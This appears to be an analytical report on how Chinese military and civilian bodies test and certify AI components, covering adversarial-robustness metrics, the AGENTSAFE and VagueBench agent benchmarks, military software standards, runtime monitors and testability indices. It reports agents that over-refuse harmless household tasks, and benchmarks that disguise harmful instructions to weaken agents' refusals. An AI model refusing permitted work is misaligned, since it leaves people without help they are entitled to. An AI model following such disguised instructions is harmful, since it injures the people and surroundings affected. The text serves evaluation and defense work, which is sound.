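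A winner would still have to pass the PLA's normal appraisal, and contest machines are often far from ready for it. In Shanghai, a police college team found its ground vehicle too weak, bought a new chassis the day before competing, and worked on it until four in the morning. Its launcher then burned out at the venue and needed emergency repairs. Such improvisation is useful practice for students, but appraisal requires a fixed configuration. If organizers recorded the exact hardware and software version of every entry, an appraisal board could check whether the product submitted to it is the one that won.

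## Measuring robustness to adversarial inputs

Contest judges usually score machines on unaltered inputs, but an enemy may alter what a system's sensors receive. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model errs, although a person would see no relevant change. Several Chinese universities have built research platforms that automatically measure how well models, mostly image classifiers, withstand such changes. Open sources do not appear to document the use of these platforms in a PLA appraisal.

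### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst change an attacker could make within a stated limit. An attacker defeats model f on a picture x with the correct label y by finding a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε means little unless testers also state which norm they use to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and a common limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows either large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

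Suppose a simple model detects tanks in gray pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. If an attacker may change each pixel by 0.03, the worst combination of changes shifts the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only 0.03.

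Of 100 test pictures, the model classifies 4 incorrectly, 84 correctly by a margin of 0.5 to 3 points, and 12 correctly by more than 3 points. Its clean accuracy is 96 percent and would stay there under random noise, but its robust accuracy is 12 percent because an adversarial change can overcome margins of up to 3 points.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that neural networks fail on adversarial inputs because many tiny changes to the input add up. *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022), from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, notes that researchers still disagree about the cause.

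Developers often harden a model through adversarial training. As Sui, Wang and colleagues, in *A survey on adversarial training for robust learning*, describe it, they attack the current model to produce adversarial examples and then train it on those examples. The usual formula is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

θ is the model's parameters, E is the average over the training pictures, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Solving the inner part gives the most harmful change to each picture, and solving the outer part gives the parameters that keep the resulting loss low. A tester keeps θ fixed and works only on the inner part.

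### Attacks and certified bounds

The worst case was easy to calculate for the simple tank model. For a deep network, finding the smallest harmful change is an NP-complete problem, as Li and colleagues point out, so no known method solves it quickly for large networks. Testers instead estimate the size of that change from above and below.

Testers can measure robustness by attacking the model or by certifying it. A successful attack proves that a harmful change to the input exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Certification calculates what *ROBY* (2020) describes as a provable lower bound on the change needed to cause an error. If attacks leave 60 percent of the pictures correctly labeled and proofs cover 35 percent, robust accuracy is between 35 and 60 percent.

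One way to certify a model is randomized smoothing. The tester adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the label that the model gives most often. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change smaller than R can alter this majority label, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the majority label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99 percent, R is 0.58 in the ℓ2 norm. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, would alter each value by less than 3 steps out of 255. The guarantee is small and covers only the majority vote, so the fielded system would have to use the vote too.

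In *基于随机平滑的通用黑盒认证防御*, Li Qiao, Chen Jing and colleagues (2024) adapted randomized smoothing to models whose owners will not reveal the models' inner workings. An appraisal board might face the same problem if a supplier withheld this information. The team works in a Ministry of Education laboratory at Wuhan University.

### Fog, blur and sensor noise

Testers usually measure a model's average performance in fog instead of searching for the worst case, because the fog does not depend on the model being tested. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) applies each kind of image damage at several levels of severity and averages the error rates. If a model gets 12, 15, 20, 30 and 43 percent of pictures wrong in five levels of fog, its average error is 24 percent. If it gets 10 percent of clear pictures wrong, its relative error is the difference,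 14 percentage points.

A buyer needs to know a model's error rate in each condition as well as its relative error, the difference between the two. A model that is wrong 40 percent of the time in clear air and 45 percent in fog has a relative error of only 5 points, but it performs poorly in both conditions.

For video, the framework also includes a flip rate, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the label changes. At 25 frames per second, a flip rate of 2 percent means the label changes every two seconds on average. A low flip rate helps an operator, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a camera that labels every tank as a truck also has a flip rate of zero.

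### Beihang's AISafety platform

The framework comes from Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang University. Its 23 measures cover accuracy, the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and the smallest change to a typical picture that causes an error. The group also built AISafety, an open-source testing platform. Users supply a model and labeled pictures, or choose from those provided. Li and colleagues counted 20 attacks and 5 defenses in the software in 2022. The platform also adds natural damage, such as snow and blur, to the pictures.

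Guo and colleagues published these results, among others. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger pictures in many more. AWP and Denoise are hardened models. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ2 attack (%) | ℓ∞ attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 89.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 79.9 | 63.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 |
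| ImageNet, ordinary | 82.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, Denoise | 62.0 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 1.5 |

On CIFAR-10, hardening lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points and made the model far more robust. Under a requirement that specified only 85 percent accuracy on clean images, the ordinary model would pass and the hardened one would fail. On ImageNet, Denoise lost 20 points of clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness to AutoAttack. *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes a "robustness gap" between what neural networks provide and what engineering systems need.

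Another attack in the Beihang study, which did not use the model's parameters, reduced even AWP's accuracy to 0.0 percent, compared with 50.3 percent under AutoAttack. The two attacks may not have kept to the same limit on the size of the change to the input, so a robustness score should be reported with the limit used.

The same score name can have opposite meanings in different papers. Guo and colleagues define "adversarial accuracy on black-box attacks" as the share of attacked pictures that the model labels correctly, while Li and colleagues define it as the share the model labels incorrectly, so a score of 80 percent is good under the first definition and very bad under the second.

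The framework also measures neuron coverage, or how much of each neuron's output range the test images reach. Li and colleagues treat it as a check on how thorough the test was. High coverage does not mean that a model is robust. Images altered by an ℓ∞ attack covered 93.2 percent of the normal range on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but that model's robust accuracy was zero.

### Tsinghua and RealAI

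Researchers at Tsinghua University and its spin-off RealAI prefer to report robustness as curves rather than single scores. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plots accuracy against the size of the permitted change to the input and against the attacker's effort. The group's presentation of the benchmark lists 15 attacks and 16 defenses and introduces the RealSafe platform, which the group later followed with Ares.

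Plotting accuracy against the size of the changes to an image shows trade-offs between models that a single score would miss. Suppose model A is 95 percent accurate on unaltered images and model B is 85 percent accurate. When each pixel can be changed by up to 4 steps, A's accuracy falls to 40 percent and B's to 70 percent. A is better if the enemy can hardly alter the image, and B is better if it can alter it more.

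The effort an attack requires also matters, because some attacks need thousands of trial images. An enemy can't test 20,000 images on a drone in flight but could do so on a captured one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, extended the benchmark to 55 ImageNet models and added seven datasets of images with natural changes. They found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness for a given model design. A drone maker that hardens its image classifier against attack may therefore make it less accurate in snow, and has to test for both.

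The same researchers have also studied models other than image classifiers. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests models that handle both images and text, and has co-authors from Tsinghua, RealAI and Beihang. AI-Testing, a software library with a Tsinghua project page, covers attacks on vision, text and audio models.

### Robots that follow instructions

An embodied agent is a model that perceives its surroundings and acts in them, through a robot or in a simulation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) separates tests of deliberate interference from tests of whether an agent handles hazardous tasks safely. Beihang researchers have published benchmarks that cover both, all using household tasks.

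*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gives agents pictures of 45 simulated rooms and 1,350 instructions to harm people, the surroundings or the agent itself. It also disguises each instruction in six ways, adding 8,100 more. The benchmark reports separately whether the agent recognizes the objects, whether it refuses or makes a plan, and whether the simulator can carry out the plan.

The separate scores matter because an agent that carries out no harmful instructions may just be bad at carrying out instructions. An agent running on the GLM model carried out none of the instructions to harm people, but it also carried out only 4.67 percent of harmless ones. It refused 90 percent of the instructions to harm people, which is better evidence of caution. Agents based on the other four models refused between 32 and 85 percent.

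Liu and colleagues write that the disguises greatly reduced refusals, but their averages show this only for GLM. The other four models refused more often in every category. GPT-4o, for example, refused 12 percent of the plain instructions to damage the surroundings and 48 percent of the disguised ones. The disguises were therefore a weak test of these four, and the higher refusal rates do not prove that the models are robust.

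In *VagueBench* (November 2026), Qu, Fu and colleagues tested agents without any attacker. They wrote 1,303 pairs of instructions, each with a detailed and a short version, and kept only pairs that three reviewers independently judged to mean the same thing. On average, six agents completed about 40 percent of the tasks with detailed instructions and 32 percent with short ones. GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 49.1 to 39.5 percent.

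In tests with a real robot arm, removing details from an instruction to pick up earphones cut successes from five in ten trials to one in ten. If the wording made no difference, a drop at least that large would happen about 7 percent of the time, so the simulated results are stronger evidence. Military testers have an obvious reason to check this, because soldiers in a hurry give short orders.

### How close each project is to the military

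| Work | Institutional link | Funding or stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang framework and AISafety | One co-author from the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation, with no parent body named | AISafety's project page names defense among fields that use AI, but its demonstrations involve images, text and speech |
| AGENTSAFE and VagueBench | Beihang and the Zhongguancun Laboratory, among others | Household tasks, with a research-only license planned for AGENTSAFE |
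| Tsinghua and RealAI benchmarks | No military body among the listed affiliations | No stated military use |
| Li and colleagues | PLA university; authors' fields include test and appraisal and defense acquisition | Civilian grants from the national science foundation and Hunan Province |
| Sui and colleagues | Co-authors from the PLA Naval Aviation University and the Wuhan Digital Engineering Institute | A survey of methods |

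The closest links to the PLA are the two reviews, which PLA researchers co-wrote. The reviews show that people who study test and appraisal know the civilian tools well, but not that a test base runs them. *CANARY*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology, presents another platform for comparing image classifiers. The institute and Beihang both have defense ties, but those ties do not show that the PLA uses either platform. The National University of Defense Technology and the state defense firms do not appear to have published a robustness platform of their own.

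### Why a good score may not carry over

Benchmarks often run attacks with their default settings, but attackers adapt to the defense they face. Li and colleagues advise against relying on the defaults. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report that AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original papers' evaluations, which had often overestimated robustness. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators*, mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets can also give a false sense of security.

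Scoring attacks one at a time also overstates robustness. Suppose a model labels 100 pictures correctly, one attack defeats it on 30 of them, and another defeats it on 30 others. Its accuracy is 70 percent under either attack, but its robust accuracy is at most 40 percent, because an enemy can pick the attack that works on each picture.

Attacks missing from the test set are harder to account for. Guo and colleagues found that models trained against one type of change to their inputs were vulnerable to others. The survey *Generalized adversarial defense against unseen attacks* (2024) concludes that robustness to specific types of attack is no longer enough. An attack-coverage ratio, such as the one in the group standard T/CICC 35019, can count only attacks that someone has already listed.

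The standard test pictures are also very small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, while a frame from an ordinary high-definition camera has about two million. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that results on CIFAR-10 do not generalize well to larger pictures, and that even simple software can detect changes at the usual limit of 8 steps.

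Physical conditions make some attacks harder, because a pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light, but these attacks can still succeed. In 2019, according to Li and colleagues, RealAI used specially patterned glasses to defeat face unlocking on 19 phone models.

An enemy in the field can also make changes that people can see. Li and colleagues consider an evaluation meaningless if the picture is obviously altered. That rule is sensible for studying a model, but a tank crew can use a visible camouflage net as long as it makes the drone misclassify the tank as a truck. A net changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. A model with a robust accuracy of 50 percent might do better or much worse against real nets, and only trials with nets would show which.

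Additional sensors, like the swarm's radar receivers, help most when they fail independently. Suppose an enemy's countermeasures defeat a drone's camera in 40 percent of encounters and its infrared sensor in 30 percent. Both fail in 12 percent of encounters if the failures are independent, but in 30 percent if everything that defeats the infrared sensor also defeats the camera. A heated, tank-shaped decoy might defeat both, for example. Testing each sensor separately would produce the same scores in either case, so testers have to attack both at once.

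## Fitting learned components into military software and airworthiness standards

A recognition model is software, but China's military software standards are based on programmers writing code to meet written requirements. Those standards cover the developer's whole process, including documents, tests and later changes.

### The main software standards

GJB 2786A-2009 sets the general requirements for developing military software. It closely follows MIL-STD-498, an American standard from 1994 that the Pentagon canceled in 1998. Developers have to use systematic, documented methods for every activity, and write their requirements, designs, code, test cases and test results to set standards. Other GJBs cover particular parts of the work:

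- **Documents.** GJB 438C-2021 took effect on March 1, 2022. 王 (2024), in *GJB 438C—2021解析及应用研究*, compares it with the previous edition and suggests how projects can tailor it.
- **Quality assurance.** GJB 439A-2013 has been in force since October 2013.
- **Capability.** GJB 5000B-2021 grades software developers on five levels of maturity.
- **Configuration management.** GJB 5235A-2021 took effect on the same day as GJB 438C.

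GJB 2786A also requires a test plan, and the document standard lists its contents. For qualities such as reliability, some firms borrow from civilian practice. *GB/T 25000.51—2016在军用软件质量特性测试中的应用研究* (杨 and 赵, 2024) adapts a civilian standard so that reviewers check each quality requirement on paper before testers run the software. The method is meant for organizations at maturity level 3 of GJB 5000B. That level describes the organization, so a level 3 firm can still produce a network that misidentifies vehicles.

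GJB 5235A, issued by the Equipment Development Department (中央军委装备发展部), is the standard most relevant to retraining. A control board considers how each proposed change would affect performance, interfaces, use, schedule and cost, then approves, rejects or postpones it. An approved change to a baseline produces a new baseline. The developer must also keep the tools and settings needed to rebuild earlier versions.

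GJB 5235A does not mention AI. The closest reference in any public GJB appears to be the entry in GJB 3206B on upgrading an "algorithm model", though a restricted standard or draft could address AI more directly.

### What flight software has to show

The public evidence on military aircraft is indirect. 罗, 杨 and 徐 (2024), in *机载软件标准GJB 5000B与DO-178C对比分析研究*, write that military airborne software now has to satisfy DO-178C, the international standard for civil flight software, as well as GJB 5000B, because airworthiness thinking has gradually entered military projects. They work for an engine technology firm in Sichuan and describe engineering practice, so their article does not establish which military aircraft have to comply.

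DO-178C sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level E software has none. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for.

Developers also have to measure structural coverage, or how much of the code their tests have exercised. Level A software requires the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). NASA's *SWE-219* defines this as testing in which every decision in the code takes every possible outcome, every condition is true at least once and false at least once, and each condition independently affects the decision's outcome.

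Suppose a drone may release a flare if the safety switch is off and either the pilot or the missile warning system requests it. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Safety off | Pilot request | Missile warning | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the safety switch, so they show that the switch matters. The first and third show the same for the pilot's request, and the last two for the missile warning.

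Structural coverage is useful because a gap gives engineers something to investigate. NASA's *SWE-189* lists four possible explanations for a gap, including a missing requirement and a case that testers forgot. *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C*, by Chen of the Shanghai Aircraft Design and Research Institute, also covers the data and control that pass between software components.

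### Where a neural network does not fit

A neural network runs the same few lines of code for every neuron. They multiply the inputs by weights, add up the results and, in a common design, replace a negative total with zero. A single photograph of a tank will usually make some totals positive and others negative, so it can exercise both outcomes of the check for a negative total. Testers could therefore report full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for this code after running the network on one image.

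In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *DeepXplore*. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of each network they tried but activated at most about a third of its neurons.

Tracing requirements to code fails for a related reason. An engineer can trace the line of code that multiplies inputs by weights to a requirement to run the network, but no particular weight implements the requirement to recognize tanks. Reviewers also can't find unwanted behavior, such as recognizing tanks by the mud around them, by tracing code back to requirements, because no separate piece of code produces that behavior.

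Learned components also make fault analysis difficult. Chinese defense developers often use a procedure called "return to zero" (归零), which the country's space industry made well known. Engineers have to locate a fault, explain its mechanism, reproduce it, correct it, and check whether other products have the same problem. If a neural network misses a tank, they can reproduce the error by showing it the same picture, and they may be able to correct it by retraining. But if they cannot explain the mechanism, they do not know which other pictures or products to check.

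Approval after a change is also hard, because a control board can see that retraining changed one file but not which behaviors changed with it. The sample change report in GJB 5235A has boxes for changes to the software environment, program, database, documents or "other", and a retrained model could plausibly go under several of them. The report also has a yes-or-no field for whether the change was successful, but neither answer fits a model that performs better in snow and worse on sand after retraining.

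### Group standards as a source of repairs

Much of the public work on these problems has gone into group standards. Liang and colleagues describe an early example, T/CESA 1026-2018, as China's first group standard for deep-learning algorithms. An open-source AI alliance drafted it with 15 organizations, including the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. It covers assessment during requirements, design, implementation and operation, so evaluators would start work before there was a network to test.

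GB/T 45225-2025, a recommended national standard, has since extended the subject of T/CESA 1026 to the national level. It appears in the reference list of T/CICC 35019-2025. Its title is almost the same as that of T/CESA 1026, but this does not prove that it formally replaced the earlier standard.

CICC followed with a series of standards on "complex intelligent systems". It issued T/CICC 35012 on reliability in September 2025. On November 20 it issued T/CICC 35018 on functional safety, T/CICC 35019 on testability and T/CICC 35020 on maintainability. Functional safety here means that the safety-related parts of a system work correctly and prevent unacceptable harm.

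The defense industry took a large part in drafting the testability standard:

- A research institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation
- The ordnance industry's software engineering and evaluation center
- The information science academy of China Electronics Technology Group
- The Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, an aviation research body

Beihang University and its reliability institute also took part, along with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Acoustics. No PLA unit is on the list. The functional safety standard is more directly connected to military standards, because the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment helped draft both it and GJB 5235A. That gives the PLA's standards writers an easy way to learn about the CICC work, but it doesn't show that they have adopted it.

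Group standards have limited legal force. China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, allows associations to issue them for their members to adopt by agreement or for anyone to use voluntarily. Group standards may not set weaker technical requirements than mandatory national standards. The law leaves military standards to separate rules from the State Council and the Central Military Commission. A PLA purchasing office could make a group standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, but open sources do not appear to show such a contract for the CICC series.

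### Controlling the weights and the training data

One solution is to manage a neural network's weights as data and approve them separately from the program. Flight software already includes data handled this way. For example, an engine controller may use a separate table of fuel settings so that engineers can adjust the engine without rewriting the program.

In *基于 DO-178C的参数数据项适航审定策略*, 钟, 谈 and colleagues (2025) at China's civil aviation certification center propose a way to certify these files. They found that Chinese manufacturers had unclear strategies and too little evidence. Under their proposal, data embedded in a program is certified as part of that program, while a separate data file gets its own planning, development and verification.

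The proposal concerns ordinary parameter data, but a file of network weights could be handled the same way. This would make clear which file the authorities approved, but it would not solve the problem of checking the contents, because DO-178C requires each element of a data file to have the correct value. An engineer can compare 400 fuel settings with the engine's requirements, but a network may have 25 million weights, and no requirement specifies what any one of them should be.

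Developers therefore need to control the training data too. T/CICC 35018 recommends recording why and how developers collected a dataset, how they labeled it, and its version history and known limitations. Automated checks should reject data with the wrong format or an unusual distribution before training begins. Several people should label the same items so that developers can measure how often the labelers agree.

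These records allow a weaker kind of tracing. For example, a reviewer could trace a requirement to recognize tanks in snow to 4,000 labeled training pictures and 800 separate test pictures. If there were no snowy pictures, the reviewer would have found a serious gap. If there were, they would show that the developer tried to teach the network the skill, but the reviewer would still need the test results to see whether the network learned it.

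GJB 5235A also applies to software that a contractor buys or reuses. A firm that starts from a downloaded model would presumably have to identify that model, control changes to it and audit it, as it does with its own code.

Rebuilding a network is harder than rebuilding a program. Training uses random numbers, so the developer has to save the starting seed as well as the data and tools. Even then, the order of the arithmetic can change the result. In a common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1, so processors that add numbers in a varying order can produce slightly different weights from the same data.

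The simplest answer is to freeze the trained file and copy it exactly. The frozen file should be the version that will fly, because engineers often compress a network to fit a small onboard computer, and compression can change its outputs. T/CICC 35019 calls for comparing the network before and after compression. If testers judged only the original model, the approved file would be a different network from the one they tested.

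However, freezing conflicts with other parts of the CICC series. T/CICC 35020 includes safe "hot updates", which normally means changing software while it runs. A military user who wanted both freezing and hot updates would need to decide who approves an update and what happens to a vehicle that receives one during a mission.

### Monitors and operating limits

Another fix is to limit the harm the network can do, because nobody can fully check it. A separate runtime monitor compares the network's commands with a safety boundary. If a command would cross the boundary, the monitor blocks it and a simple backup controller takes over. CICC wants the monitor's logic to be simple enough for formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Civil aviation researchers are studying the approach too. *Survey of research status and development of runtime assurance technology*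 (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on it, and its lead author, Dong Lei, specializes in certifying aircraft electronics.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay at least 100 meters above the ground. The backup controller needs half a second to react and can then slow the descent by 5 meters per second squared. If the drone is descending at 20 meters per second, it loses

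20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 meters

before it levels off. The monitor has to intervene at 150 meters, or at 160 if the altimeter can be wrong by 10 meters. If the drone descends at 40 meters per second, it loses 180 meters, so the monitor has to intervene at 290. Testers can check these figures without knowing why the network wants to descend.

A monitor helps less if the same fault can make both it and the network fail. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the drone breaks the limit about once in a million hours. But if both rely on the same altimeter, and it gives a dangerously high reading once in 100,000 hours, that fault alone causes ten times as many violations. CICC therefore asks evaluators to check that the monitor's resources and ways of failing are independent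 of the main system's.

Monitors work well for altitude, speed and permitted areas because engineers can write the limits as rules. They are much less useful for target recognition, because a developer who could write a simple rule to identify tanks reliably would not need the network. An enemy might also trigger the backup on purpose, for example by feeding the altimeter a false low reading so that the drone climbs into view of enemy radar.

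Developers can also restrict where and when they use the network. CICC calls the permitted conditions the operational design domain, and wants developers to define them precisely enough for the system to move to its lowest-risk state when it can't continue safely. The system can use a clock to enforce a rule against flying at night, but recognizing an unfamiliar scene is harder, and false alarms can be a serious problem.

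Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90 percent of unfamiliar scenes and 5 percent of familiar ones. If one scene in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 scenes will produce 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so a drone that returned to base at every alarm would usually be responding to a false one.

CICC also suggests watching for drift, a change in the data that reaches a system in service. Its formula takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, F from training and Fₙ from use:

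D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

If 20 percent of training pictures and 65 percent of winter pictures fall below a certain brightness, D is at least 0.45. A unit could use this to detect that its camera is working in darker conditions than the training covered. The same measurement might miss a new camouflage net that hides a tank without changing the picture's brightness.

The functional safety standard gives formulas for many such measures but sets no pass marks. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets found, but the standard's formula omits a factor of 2, apparently by mistake. A perfect detector would therefore score 0.5 instead of 1.

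### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. CICC's version is the safety case (安全档案), which it describes as a core document for convincing a regulator or certifier. A developer starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each.

The main claim for the drone might be that it stays above 100 meters when descending at up to 20 meters per second. This depends on smaller claims about the altimeter's error, the monitor's reaction time and the backup controller's ability to slow the descent. Calibration records, timing tests and flight trials could support those.

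If the operator later adds a heavy sensor and the drone can slow its descent at only 4 meters per second squared, it loses 60 meters of altitude instead of 50. With the altimeter's error included, a monitor set to 160 meters could then let the drone fall to 90. The problem is easy to find in the case because the old braking figure is one of the claims that the 160-meter setting depends on.

The same structure could reduce the work after retraining. If the monitor and backup controller are independent of the network, retraining it does not invalidate the trials that showed they can stop a descent. The board would still have to retest how well the drone does its job, because a retrained network could trigger the backup on every approach, which would prevent a crash but make the drone useless for reconnaissance.

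CICC's standard T/CICC 35018 requires developers to keep updating the case after approval with operating data and accidents, analyze the effects of every model change, and run a full set of regression tests. Running the full set is more demanding than repeating selected tests, but someone still has to decide whether it covers enough.

### The testability index

T/CICC 35019 instead covers testability, which it defines as how effectively, thoroughly and repeatably people can test a system with given resources. It groups 23 ratios under nine dimensions.

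| Dimension | What evaluators want to know | Ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Can testers see what the system is doing and notice faults? | 5 |
| Controllability | Can they set random seeds and introduce faults? | 3 |
| Decomposability | Can they test stages and modules separately? | 2 |
| Isolability | Do test data and faults stay contained? | 3 |
| Reproducibility | Do software versions and machines match a fixed baseline? | 2 |
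| Diagnosability | Can they find the cause of a fault? | 1 |
| Coverability | How much do the tests reach? | 4 |
| Automatability | How much testing and monitoring runs automatically? | 2 |
| Data testability | How often do labels conflict? | 1 |

Observability also includes the delay between a fault and a useful alarm, measured in units of time. Evaluators normalize the results, combine them within each dimension using weights chosen by experts, and then combine the nine dimensions with another set of weights into a testability index from 0 to 1. A system gets an A at 0.90 or above, a B from 0.80, a C from 0.70, a D from 0.60, and an E below that.

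Suppose all nine dimensions have equal weight. If eight score 0.95 and coverability scores 0.40, the index is

(8 × 0.95 + 0.40) / 9 = 0.889

The system gets a B, which CICC describes as covering the great majority of scenarios and fault types.

The result can be even more misleading if only critical-scenario coverage is low. This ratio, one of four under coverability, is the share of planned key scenarios that testers have run and verified. If they ran and verified 8 of 20, it would be 0.40. With equal weights and every other normalized score at 0.95, coverability would be 0.8125 and the index 0.935. The system would get an A, which CICC describes as covering all key scenarios. It would still get an A, with an index of 0.924, if testers had run none of the 20.

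A buyer could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for scenario coverage. The buyer should also approve the list of scenarios, because a developer who planned only the 8 easiest ones could report 100 percent coverage. Six of the 23 ratios divide by the number of planned items.

Normalization can also distort the scores. The standard uses min-max normalization, as CICC's scoring standard does, but does not specify where the minimum and maximum come from. If evaluators take them from the systems they are comparing, three systems with scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 get 0, 0.5 and 1. Fixed limits of 0 and 1 would leave the scores almost equal.

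Some definitions also need correction. CICC calculates the "probability of test data contamination" by counting the times a system kept operational data out of the test path, so a system that separated the data perfectly could get a contamination probability of 100 percent. Under the standard's drift monitoring heading, CICC asks developers to express the system's core logic as explicit rules with repeatable results. That passage seems to belong under automation, and few neural networks could satisfy it.

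The index measures how well testers can discover a system's failures, so a high index is not evidence that the system is safe. None of the 23 ratios measures how often a drone recognizes the right target or avoids a crash. A drone with excellent logs, repeatable tests and a full set of tested scenarios could get an A and still fail to recognize most targets.

### Repeatable explanations and active neurons

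Explanation reproducibility is the share of repeated runs, with the same input and settings, in which the system gives the same explanation. Methods such as LIME use random samples, so their explanations can vary. If 41 of 50 runs point to a tank's turret and 9 point to its tracks, reproducibility is 82 percent when measured as agreement with the most common explanation.

The developer could raise the score to 100 percent by fixing the random seed, without making the explanation more faithful. Software that always highlighted the center of the picture would also score 100 percent. The score helps testers find unstable explanations, but they need a separate check for faithfulness.

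T/CICC 35019 defines neuron coverage more simply than the Beihang framework does, as the share of neurons whose output passes a chosen threshold during testing. Pei and colleagues proposed this measure in *DeepXplore* as an alternative to code coverage. Their software searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made several similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors. This is good evidence for the combined search, but the search for disagreement may account for most of the errors found.

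In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage more directly by generating tests that increased it. Raising coverage led to tests that found fewer defects, used less natural inputs and produced outputs concentrated in fewer classes. These results are a strong reason not to reward developers for raising coverage.

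Full neuron coverage can also miss a fault. If one neuron responds to snow and another to dim light, a picture of snow at noon and a picture without snow at dusk together activate both neurons, but neither picture tests the network on snow at dusk.

The measure may still help testers find gaps in their tests. If hundreds of neurons stay inactive throughout a trial, the test pictures may lack something that was common in training. With ordinary code, engineers who find an untested line can read it and work out which test is missing. They can't read an inactive neuron this way, so they have to search for pictures that activate it and then judge whether the drone is likely to see anything similar.

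## Testing and reliability in China's diplomatic papers

China's diplomatic papers on military AI state the government's official position, unlike CICC's standards, which contain detailed measures but have no government authority. None of the papers describes a test. They are written for other governments, and the Foreign Ministry, which publishes most of them, has no power over the PLA's test bases.

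Many of the papers come from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. A CCW group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017.

### What the official texts contain

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers military AI in general. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) followed eight months later. China has also answered two requests from the UN Secretary-General for countries' views. Its answer on autonomous weapons is in a 2024 United Nations report, and its answer on military AI is the ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The latest major text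 is the arms-control white paper on the ministry's website.

| Date | Testing and reliability | Human control and responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Better reliability and capacity for assessment; no "premature use" of dangerous technology | "Human suspension at any time"; final responsibility with people; trained operators |
| August 2022 | "More specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution" | Acceptable weapons "always under human control" |
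| May 2024 | "Necessary risk mitigation measures" for acceptable weapons | AI "always under human control" |
| April 2025 | "A testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | Weapons under human control; final responsibility with people |
| November 2025 | "A quality control system and risk response mechanism" | Human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" |

The 2025 submission addresses testing most directly, but China wrote that countries "should promote the establishment of" such a system, which is a proposal and not a description of Chinese practice. The submission doesn't define the risk levels or say who would do the testing. A working scheme might, for example, require 59 trials without a failure for a low-risk system and 2,995 for a high-risk one, which would support success rates of 95 and 99.9 percent, respectively. In the white paper, China likewise only "highlights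 the necessity to establish" quality control.

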